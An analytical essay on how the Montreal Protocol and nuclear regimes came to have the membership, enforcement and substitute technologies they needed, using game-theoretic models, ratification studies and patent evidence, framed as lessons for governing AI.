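# How past governance regimes created the conditions for their own success, and what carries over to AI

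## What it means for a regime to create its own conditions

An international regime is a treaty or set of rules together with the bodies and procedures that run it. States have set up regimes to share out fish stocks, lower tariffs and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, more people have wanted one for advanced artificial intelligence, and they often argue from precedent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the world had regulated a dangerous technology before, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

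That agency, the IAEA, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It opened in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the United Nations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits parties without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting. States began signing the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970.

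The Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to it in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. By September 1999, it had 170 parties (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

Scholars who ask why some regimes succeed tend to produce lists. The one in *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* includes membership, money, a secretariat, a scientific body, information sharing and enforcement. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) draws its list from 147 articles and puts more weight on credible leadership and room to adapt. Such lists are also used to explain failure. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses one (incentives, compliance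 mechanisms, organised supporters) to explain why a code on recruiting foreign health workers had changed little in four rich countries after four years. Popular accounts add a cheap substitute for whatever the treaty bans, and writers on arms control usually add reliable verification.

Yet several of these features were missing when the most admired regimes began. DeSombre writes that when governments started to negotiate over ozone, nobody had observed the damage, there was no obvious substitute for CFCs, and industry expected any substitute to be expensive. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, called Montreal "an unlikely success story" in a chapter heading in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999). The IAEA had no tested inspection system in 1957, and according to Röhrlich, several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop the bomb from spreading.

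A list of success factors drawn from a mature regime can mislead someone who is thinking of starting one, because the regime may have produced some of those factors itself. A government that finds neither wide membership nor working verification in place for AI should wait if a regime needs them at the start, but would be mistaken to wait if a regime can produce them.

### Created and pre-existing conditions

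A created condition is something a regime needed, lacked at the start, and brought about by its own provisions or work. A pre-existing condition also helped the regime succeed, but it existed before the regime or arose independently of it.

Montreal had both created and pre-existing conditions. Its near-universal membership looks like a created one, since the parties agreed to stop trading in CFCs with states outside, which gave those states a reason to join. The structure of the chemical industry was already favourable. In a footnote on the favourable starting position, Barrett (2008), *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the companies that made the ozone-destroying chemicals happened to be the ones best placed to develop replacements.

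Similar distinctions already exist in the literature. DeSombre separates what the design of the ozone treaties achieved from "a number of fortuitous factors". Kalfagianni and Young report a distinction between benign problems, where states want much the same thing, and malign ones, where they do not, and they treat both as separate from the design of the agreement. But a design feature is at most a cause of a created condition. For example, a trusted inspectorate is a condition a regime can create, but a treaty can provide for inspectors on its first day and still have no inspectorate that anyone trusts twenty years later.

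### Free riding, leakage and self-enforcing agreements

Suppose two countries pollute the same sea, and both would gain if both stopped. Each bears the full cost of its own clean-up but gets only part of the benefit, so each does better by continuing to pollute, whatever its neighbour does. Both therefore continue, and both end up worse off than if they had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without doing one's share, and many of the world's 190 or so countries could do it.

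When only some countries restrict an activity, it also tends to move to places without the restriction, which is called leakage. If half the world limits a polluting industry, the other half can make the same goods more cheaply and will expand. The countries that held back then get a smaller reduction in pollution than they expected for what they gave up.

Within a country, a contract and a court would deal with much of this. No court has the same power over countries, since the International Court of Justice cannot compel an offender to defend itself or bear a penalty. A state may also decline to join a treaty, or leave one after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett therefore concludes that treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to stay in and do its share, given what the others are doing.

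*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) adds that it is harder to stop states from staying out of a treaty than to stop them from cheating. The worst a party can credibly do by cheating is behave as it would have outside the treaty, so a penalty heavy enough to stop states from staying out is also heavy enough to stop them from cheating. Free riding can persist even with full membership, because states can all join a treaty that requires very little of them. Barrett's later paper gives the example of the UN's framework convention on climate change. Nearly every state had joined it by 2008 and compliance was perfect, but it did not require its parties to cut emissions.

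How much can a self-enforcing treaty achieve? In a chapter for FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett works through a case of ten identical countries with a shared pollution problem. Country *i* cuts its pollution by an amount *q*, the ten cuts add up to *Q*, and the country's net benefit is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2

where *w* is what a unit of anyone's cut is worth to each country and *c* sets how fast the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts until the next unit costs it as much as that unit is worth to it, which happens at *w*/*c*. Parties to a treaty count the benefit to one another as well, so with *k* parties each cuts *k* times as much. With *w* = 10 and *c* = 0.25 the results are these:

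| Parties | Cut by each party | Net benefit to each party | Net benefit to each non-party | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Once two countries have joined, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, though every country would be far better off if all ten took part.

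The number three comes from this formula. Other formulas give anything from no members to all of them, but a large membership is stable only where cooperation adds little. This is because when many countries share a problem, one departure barely hurts the rest, and they will punish it only lightly because punishing hurts them too. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reaches a similarly pessimistic result with a model in which countries interact repeatedly. Repetition is the standard solution to the prisoners' dilemma, since patient players can threaten to stop cooperating for good. It works less well among three or more countries that are free to renegotiate, because after a breach they will be tempted to negotiate a new deal instead of carrying out the threat.

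Real countries are not identical, and Barrett built these models for environmental problems. They fit nuclear restraint less well, since a state may care more about whether one neighbour has the bomb than about restraint worldwide. More importantly here, the table treats *w* and *c* as fixed, whereas a regime that creates its own conditions changes them. A cheap substitute lowers *c*. A benefit that only members receive raises the value of joining, and if it grows with membership, there may be a tipping point, a level of membership above which every state still outside would be better off joining. States then face a coordination problem, in which each wants to do what most others are doing. In a slide, Barrett (2016) describes the international system as very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

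### Treaties that write down what states would have done anyway

If a treaty doesn't change those numbers, Barrett's theory predicts that it will do little more than codify what its parties would have done without it. *Prisoners to me, me, me* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's book on the subject, describes failure as doing no better than what would have happened anyway. By that standard, a treaty can fail even with many members and full compliance.

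Some treaties seem to require mostly what their signatories are already doing. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required European states to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 level. According to *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), most signatories had already made the cut, or were well on the way, when they adopted it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, applied the same suspicion to scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had inferred that enforcement matters little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. It is more likely that the orchestra has switched to easier music than that rehearsals are useless. We therefore need to know a treaty's depth, which is how far it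 requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They illustrate the point with two states that both start from tariffs of 100 per cent and punish a breach by suspending cooperation. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the suspension lasts two periods. Even a permanent suspension can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. Shallow treaties need only light punishment, so compliance with them is very weak evidence of how states would behave under deep ones.

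Sandler and Murdoch suggested that even the Montreal Protocol might be largely symbolic. They found that national income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation in how far countries cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s, a pattern they thought entirely consistent with states acting alone. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, replied that many of their emission figures were imputed, and that the imputed figures overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, answered that they had used the figures policymakers had at the time. That is a fair defence if the question is what governments believed, but it helps less in establishing how far they had actually cut emissions.

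The dispute also concerns only the beginning of the regime. In 1987 rich countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and by 1992 they had agreed to end it by 1996. Even if Sandler and Murdoch are right about the opening targets, the treaty could still have brought about much of what followed.

### A test in four parts

These arguments set the standard of proof. To call a condition created, one needs evidence for each of the following:

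1. The condition was absent when the regime began.
2. A provision of the regime, or a body working under it, could plausibly have produced the condition.
3. The condition appeared afterwards.
4. Researchers have checked the rival explanations, and these do not account for it.

Showing that a condition was absent before a regime is harder than it sounds, because a solved problem looks as though it was always going to be solved. Barrett remarks that protecting the ozone layer seems easy only in hindsight. The evidence therefore has to come from what people knew and could do at the time. A condition may also have been partly present. Before 1987, for example, US regulation had already pushed American companies to do some research on CFC substitutes.

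The claim that a regime created its own conditions is plausible only if a particular clause can be linked to the behaviour of particular people. For example, an exporter who would lose a market under the clause might press the government to join. Saying that "the treaty raised awareness" is not enough. Timing alone is even weaker evidence, because many other things also happened after 1987.

Most claims of this kind are weakest at ruling out other explanations. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, warns that states write treaties for a purpose and choose whether to ratify them, so members and non-members differ for reasons unrelated to the treaty's effects. Comparing the two groups can also understate those effects if states that never ratified adopt the treaty's norms. Dugoua (2023) provides an example of a proper check in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*.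 If firms had been hiding finished CFC substitutes, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed, but Dugoua found that they climbed gradually.

Some conditions will have come partly from luck and partly from the regime. DeSombre, for example, credits both "happy coincidence" and well-designed incentives for the fact that CFC producers also invented the replacements, and that explanation may be correct.

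### The trouble with choosing successes

People study the Montreal Protocol, the IAEA and the NPT because they are famous, and they are famous largely because they lasted, so they are a poor sample of regimes. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and ran a meta-analysis on the 82 of higher quality. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance, where a state that breaks the rules can lose something it wants.

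*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature negotiators can choose that showed promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no association with better results. This casts doubt on whether inspection alone can make a regime succeed, but it does not settle the question, because the finding is an average across fields as different as human rights and shipping and could hide a single inspectorate that worked.

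A few successes can show that a regime is able to create conditions it lacks, but not how often this happens or which provision was responsible, since regimes that failed may have had the same provision. Funds for poorer members, scientific panels and inspection clauses all appear in treaties that achieved little. A provision can be called a cause of success only if regimes that had it did better than otherwise similar regimes that did not.

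## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions that made joining worthwhile

In Barrett's ten-country model, membership stopped at three. The Montreal Protocol has 197 members and, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), no state has ever withdrawn from it. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009. Membership was much narrower at first, and very few developing countries besides Mexico joined before 1990.

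Most accounts explain the change by trade. For example, *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, says that restrictions on trade with non-parties gave states strong incentives to join, and that a fund made compliance affordable for poorer ones. Rabe (2026) gives much the same reasons and adds that the chemical industry was divided. The trade explanation fits South Korea fairly well, but India and China much less well.

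### What Article 4 prohibits

Article 4 of the Protocol governs trade between parties and non-parties, first in the chemicals themselves, then in goods that contain them, and then in goods made using them but not containing them. Halons, listed with CFCs below, are chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

| Trade with non-parties | When parties had to stop it |
|---|---|
| Imports of the main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1990 |
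| Exports of the main CFCs and halons | 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of listed products containing them | Within a year of May 1992 |
| Imports of products made with them | Never: parties dropped the idea in 1993 |
| Imports and exports of other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 |

The 1987 text restricted exports less than the table suggests. It prohibited only developing-country parties from selling to non-parties. Rich countries, which made most of the chemicals, could keep selling to them, but from 1 January 1993 those exports would count against their own limits. The treaty caps each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes, imports nothing and sells 30 tonnes to a non-party. Its consumption is 70 tonnes through 1992 and 100 tonnes from 1993. To keep its consumption at 70 tonnes, the country must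 either give up the sale or cut domestic use by 30 tonnes. If the customer joins the treaty, the country can subtract the 30 tonnes again. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join.

Later amendments banned all parties from exporting to non-parties. For the main CFCs and halons, the ban began on the same day as the counting rule, so the rule probably had most of its effect before it began, by giving exporters more than five years' notice.

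The parties listed six categories of products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of those products. They never drew up similar lists for the chemicals added later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start, and the main producers had joined by then.

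Products made with CFCs but not containing them were a much larger group. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC solvents, and food companies used CFCs for flash-freezing. The treaty did not ban these goods. It required the parties to decide by the start of 1994 whether a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that a laboratory could find traces in some goods at great expense, and in others, such as the electronics, could find nothing at all. The panel judged the cost far greater than the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties accepted its advice that year in Bangkok. (A ban on software developed with restricted chips would run into the same difficulty.)

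Parties also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs to non-parties and to stop subsidising such exports. This made it harder for a state to stay outside the protocol and build its own plants.

A non-party is exempt from the trade restrictions if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and it has supplied the data to prove it. The penalty therefore depends on what a state does about CFCs, whether or not it has signed the protocol. World trade rules generally forbid discrimination between like goods from different countries, with exceptions for measures such as environmental protection. The OECD lists the exemption among the points that would help defend Article 4 in a dispute, though nobody had needed to test this defence by the time of the review.

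Barrett, writing about climate treaties, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The exemption helped make the Montreal Protocol's restrictions legitimate. Governments also had a selfish reason to apply the import bans, which made them more credible. The bans protected firms in member countries from rivals that might otherwise have moved production abroad and shipped the goods back. The OECD found very few documented cases of such relocation, though wide membership also left firms with few places to go.

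Article 4 also defines non-parties separately for each chemical. In the consolidated text, published as *The Ozone Treaties*, a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, even if it joined the Protocol years before. Every amendment therefore gives states that have not ratified it a new reason to do so. They did not all ratify immediately. By September 1997, 163 states had ratified the Protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the amendments.

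### The tipping point

A made-up example shows how restrictions of this kind can make membership spread. Let *c* be what joining costs a state, after subtracting any benefits it gets from membership apart from trade. Let *L* be the trade it would lose if the whole world market closed to it, and *s* the share of that market inside the treaty. A state that stays out loses *L* × *s*, so it joins when

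*L* × *s* > *c*

With a joining cost of 6 and a maximum trade loss of 10, the tipping point is 60 per cent of the market. If half the market is inside the agreement, a state loses 5 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it stays out. If 70 per cent is inside, the state loses 7 by staying out, so it joins. Its own market is then inside too, which raises the loss for every state still outside.

If the parties pay each new member 3, the net cost of joining falls to 3 and the tipping point falls to 30 per cent. A treaty that was stuck with half the market inside will now grow until everyone has joined. The trade restrictions will then cost nobody anything, because no one will be left outside the treaty.

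The example also shows how a trade restriction can fail. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from a simple model that linking trade to a public good at best creates a coordination game, which can settle on a bad outcome as well as a good one. While membership is below the tipping point, each state does better to stay out as long as the others do, and the restriction does nothing to bring in the first members.

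The ozone treaty had the advantage that a few economies already used most of the chemicals it would control. In figures that OECD reproduces for 20 countries and blocs, the United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for nearly three quarters of the use of the main CFCs and halons in 1986, weighted by the damage each chemical does. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) notes that for some nations, including the United States, acting on ozone was worthwhile even if no other country did, so at least the United States had little need of a trade threat.

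Developing countries did not rush to join, even though three quarters of the market was inside the protocol from the beginning. The timing of the trade restrictions is probably part of the reason. In 1989 the first import ban was a year away and the export and product bans were further off, so a government could wait and see.

Some states also have less to lose from the trade restriction, because they export few of the affected goods and could make their own CFCs. If such a state's maximum trade loss is 4 and joining still costs 6, it won't join even if every other state has. With a payment of 3, it joins once members make up more than 75 per cent of the market. For a state like this, the trade restriction works only in combination with a payment.

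### South Korea

South Korea seemed able to stay out of the Protocol. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD judged that it could probably have become self-sufficient in them. Early estimates of the cost of adapting far exceeded any aid it could expect.

Korea also had an electronics industry that exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992. Circuit boards cleaned with CFCs would have fallen under a possible ban on products made with the chemicals, but the parties abandoned that ban in 1993. If the threat of it influenced Korea, that may have been only because nobody had yet established that customs officers couldn't enforce it.

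The OECD lists six other reasons for Korea to join. Public concern about the ozone layer had risen sharply. Aid and technical help were available, as was a ten-year delay for developing countries. The counting rule gave exporters of the chemicals an incentive to lobby their customers. Large multinationals had also made clear that they were moving to new technologies.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Aid was small next to the expected cost, and Korea later agreed to a request not to draw on the fund at all, after its consumption per head had temporarily exceeded the limit for developing-country status. The delay made joining cheaper, but not attractive to a country able to supply itself. Public concern also existed in many countries that had not yet joined. The shift by the multinationals is harder to dismiss, because a Korean manufacturer that expected its customers to demand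 CFC-free goods would have wanted to change anyway. The treaty had itself encouraged that shift.

The trade threat is therefore still the best single explanation, but mostly because it fits the timing and the size of the exports. The OECD relies on commentators' judgement here and does not describe the discussions inside the Korean government.

### The Multilateral Fund

India and China together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population and used very few CFCs. India's consumption in 1986 was 2,390 tons, weighted as before, against 364,000 in the United States. Both expected to use far more as their people began to buy refrigerators, and neither had done much to cause the problem. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per head, and applied the trade bans to those that stayed out. Even so, both governments made it clear that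 they would join only if they received adequate financial help.

Developing countries also wanted technology on preferential and non-commercial terms. Rich countries would promise only "fair and most favourable conditions", and the two sides were still arguing about this in the late 1990s. They did agree on money. In London in 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, at first on an interim basis, to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Rich countries set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. They added $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

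Developing countries got seven of the 14 seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a two-thirds majority among both developing and developed countries, so neither side can outvote the other. The committee was also willing to refuse requests. According to DeSombre, at its third meeting it rejected every work programme proposed by the international agencies that were to carry out the projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. By 1997 the World Bank, the largest of these agencies, had a $250 million portfolio that it expected to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of the chemicals, at roughly $5,000 a tonne.

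The parties also wrote the bargain into the treaty. Article 5 provides that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on whether they receive the financial and technical help. A country that cannot comply because the help has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it while the parties consider the matter. This gave rich countries a reason to keep paying after developing countries had joined.

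Membership rose quickly after the London meeting. The OECD argues that the Fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that once they had joined, the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. It acknowledges that nobody can separate the effects of the Fund from those of the trade restrictions. The timing supports the claim about the Fund, since the grace period and the trade threat were both in place before 1990 and had attracted very few developing countries. But the trade bans were also getting closer to taking effect in those years, which may be why some states joined after London.

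*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position and did not fully use it. On that view, universal membership could have cost much more. The paper also describes the ten-year grace period as a source of instability in the agreement. Some evidence supports this. Use of the main chemicals nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India between 1986 and 1994, and the OECD reports that some countries rushed to build production capacity to qualify for more compensation.

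The delay both helped and hurt the countries that had it. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-parties had not yet begun, so something else must have caused the fall, perhaps foreign buyers' preferences. China later brought its phase-out forward by five years.

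### Evidence from ratification dates

If the trade restrictions worked as in the example, each ratification should have made the next one more likely. Economists call decisions of this kind strategic complements. In ordinary free riding, a state has less reason to contribute the more others do, which makes the decisions strategic substitutes. Researchers can look for either pattern in the record of who ratified and when.

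Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, models ratification of the Montreal Protocol as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join or wait. Membership becomes more attractive to all governments over time, and other states' decisions can speed up or delay a government's own. Wagner estimated the size and direction of that influence from ratification dates, then ran the model with particular influences removed. According to *The Participation Dilemma*, a literature survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), Wagner found that one government's ratification strongly encouraged others to ratify, which shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. Trade relationships had the largest effect, shortening it by 11 per cent.

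Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Cooperate?* (2003). They analyzed ratification with a correlated probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no choices in which one country's choice may depend on another's. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out, but they also found little evidence that countries had followed their largest trading partners. They concluded that most nations had acted without regard for what others did.

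Wagner's method suits the question better. Nearly every state eventually ratified, so a yes-or-no model can only record which states had done so by a chosen date, while the ratification dates also show who moved after whom. But Wagner's estimates depend on a model of how governments reason, and states also join in clusters because they all receive the same news at once. The model's rising benefit of membership is meant to account for this, but may not do so fully. The finding of Beron and colleagues would also fit Sandler and Murdoch's view that governments were mostly acting in their individual interests.

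Even taken at face value, the effect Wagner estimates is modest. If 208 days is 12 per cent of the wait, the average state would have taken nearly five years to join without it, and a difference of seven months is too small to explain why the treaty became universal. But the estimate is an average, and a country in South Korea's position may have felt far more pressure than most.

A comparison across treaties is more persuasive, because it includes regimes that had no trade clause. Bellelli and colleagues describe a study of six treaties and 175 countries by the political economist Eric Neumayer. A country's level of imports and exports was related to ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, the convention on trade in endangered species, and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. The other three included the Kyoto Protocol on climate.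 Six treaties are a small sample and they differ in many other ways, but we would expect this pattern if trade clauses matter. Bellelli and colleagues also cite larger studies, which found that treaties were more likely to be ratified if they offered developing countries money or technical help.

The treaty therefore created its own near-universal membership, though other factors helped. It lacked that membership in 1989 and gained it after adopting Article 4's trade restrictions and the Fund, which could plausibly have produced it. The rival explanations are better at explaining why some rich countries took part early than why South Korea, India or China joined.

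### Smuggling, CFC-11 and the Kigali Amendment

Article 4 punishes states for staying out, but it does much less about firms that break the rules inside member states, which is where the problems arose.

Rich countries ended production of CFCs for most of their own uses at the end of 1995, but millions of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed refilling, and the replacements cost more than black-market CFCs. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and Russia was still making them in breach of its obligations. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which the controls did not cover, or declared a cargo to be in transit through a port and then sold it there. OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes smuggled a year. According to *The Economist*, only cocaine was worth more than CFCs on the streets of Miami for a time. DeSombre sees the black market partly as a side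 effect of how individual states chose to carry out the treaty, through measures that also gave industry its incentive to develop and use alternatives.

The parties responded in 1997 by requiring every member, from 2000, to license imports and exports of the chemicals, so that officials could compare one country's records with another's. They also banned any member still producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. They were willing to cut off trade with outsiders, but they rejected a proposal to do the same to members that failed to set up a licensing system.

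A more serious breach came to light two decades later. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists attributed around half or more of the increase to eastern China, chiefly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had been a party since 1991 and should have ended production by 2010. Its government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

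Scientists caught the producers after the trade clause and the licensing system had failed to expose them. They could do so because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and instruments can measure it from far away. Detection therefore depended on the properties of the chemical rather than on the treaty's design.

The parties still thought the trade clause was worth copying when they extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. These chemicals had replaced CFCs in many uses, and they warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. The amendment bans parties from trading HFCs with any state that has not accepted the limits on them. The limits took effect in 2019, but the trade ban does not begin until 2033. A state that ratifies before then may be doing so to avoid losing its HFC trade later.

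## The Montreal Protocol: rules that brought substitutes into being

A popular explanation for the ozone treaty's success is that substitutes for CFCs already existed in 1987, so governments could give the chemicals up at little cost. *The New York Times* made this claim in 2002, as Dugoua notes. Sunstein says, more carefully, that American industry began to accept controls in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. The explanation fits Barrett's theory that states sign treaties mostly when cooperation costs them little. It also fits the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided cancers.

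If the explanation is right, cheap substitutes existed before the regime, which only benefited from them. DeSombre rejects that explanation, and Sunstein concedes in a footnote that the protocol may have forced the development of some of the technology.

### What chemists knew in 1987

The dispute is partly about what counts as a substitute. Deodorant makers could replace CFC sprays with pumps or roll-ons, and factories could recycle CFCs or waste less. These options were cheap and well known. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, which needed a fluid that behaved very much like a CFC.

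Chemists knew roughly where to look for a substitute. The chlorine in CFCs destroys ozone, so they wanted molecules of a similar shape with less chlorine. CFC-12, for example, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. The first patents on such compounds date from the 1930s. But chemists still had much to learn about their toxicity and how they would behave in the atmosphere, and nobody had worked out how to make most of them cheaply in bulk. Two were already in production, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one, but according to Dugoua, neither could replace CFCs in all their uses.

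The cost of cutting CFCs was therefore low for a good part of the reduction, then rose steeply towards an unknown figure. Halving their use might be fairly cheap, but ending it would take years of research.

Firms had already tried that research and given up. By the late 1970s DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several replacements, all too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little prospect of new regulation, and they stopped work around 1981. In 1986 the American industry's lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, still said it expected no fully satisfactory alternative in the foreseeable future. The lobby had reasons to say this whether or not it was true, so the firms' decision to stop research is better evidence than the lobby's statement.

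### Patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua's study, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, measures research on fourteen candidate substitutes. Twelve come from a December 1988 report on how possible substitutes would behave in the atmosphere, and the other two come from histories of the period. Dugoua searched American patents and the journals in the ScienceDirect database for every name for each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few date from before 1987, and the numbers climb steeply after that.

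Chemical research might have been growing anyway. To check, Dugoua compared the fourteen with 28 chemicals from the American list of hazardous air pollutants, which includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these pollutants in similar ways, but they have nothing to do with ozone. The 28 were those whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the substitutes:

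effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

By this measure, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, a rise of almost 400 per cent from the earlier average of 5.4. Each also gained about 13 extra articles a year, on top of an earlier average of about two.

Those figures are probably too high, because nearly four in ten of the patents mention more than one of the molecules and the method counts each of these patents more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the fourteen molecules as a single chemical and compared it with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of pollutants that matched its record up to 1985. This gives 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of about 135 and 177 per cent. The first method implies 294 extra patents a year across the fourteen molecules, but the smaller estimate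 is safer. With either method, the rise in patents becomes statistically significant in 1989, two years after governments signed the protocol.

European producers suspected at the time that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. The gradual climb in patents counts against this. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because suppliers had to test new solvents and coolants with their customers, and risky, because a rival could patent the same molecule first. In addition, 87 per cent of the 566 firms that filed patents on these molecules after 1987 had never done so before, although the experienced minority still produced 57 per cent of the patents. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and another American producer, Allied, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some of the technology.

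Consumers alarmed by pictures of the ozone hole over Antarctica might also have pushed firms into the research. Dugoua used EPA records to identify six substitutes used only where consumers never see them, such as in industrial chillers and precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of these rose sharply too.

The study is less conclusive about what caused the rise. Scientists drew up the list of twelve molecules after firms had started working on some of them, which could exaggerate the increase, though the chemistry left few other candidates. The bigger problem is that the estimate combines the effects of everything after 1987 that affected CFCs but not the other pollutants, including the treaty and its amendments, the 1990 American law that put them into effect, and the stronger evidence in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. We can't tell from patent counts how much of this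 the United States would have done alone. The one earlier example, the American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978, is not encouraging, because patents on the fourteen molecules barely changed. But aerosol makers had easy alternatives, so that ban is a poor guide to what a stricter American law would have achieved.

### Why DuPont came to want international rules

DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986, a year before the treaty. The prospect of regulation could have caused this change, but the treaty itself cannot have.

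*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains it largely by DuPont's commercial interests. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many plants, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. European firms had kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and American firms had lost about a fifth of the world market.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and found that if CFC production kept growing, ozone would fall significantly in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, agreed with the Alliance's director that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Rules that applied only to American firms would have repeated the experience with aerosols. The Alliance announced its support for international limits, and DuPont followed.

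DuPont could also expect to profit. The new chemicals would cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them voluntarily. A worldwide limit on CFCs would force customers to switch, and most could afford to, because the coolant accounts for little of a refrigerator's price. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. In October 1986, according to the OECD, DuPont announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. It had restarted its research only that year. By then governments had signed the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework agreement without binding limits, and were negotiating the protocol.

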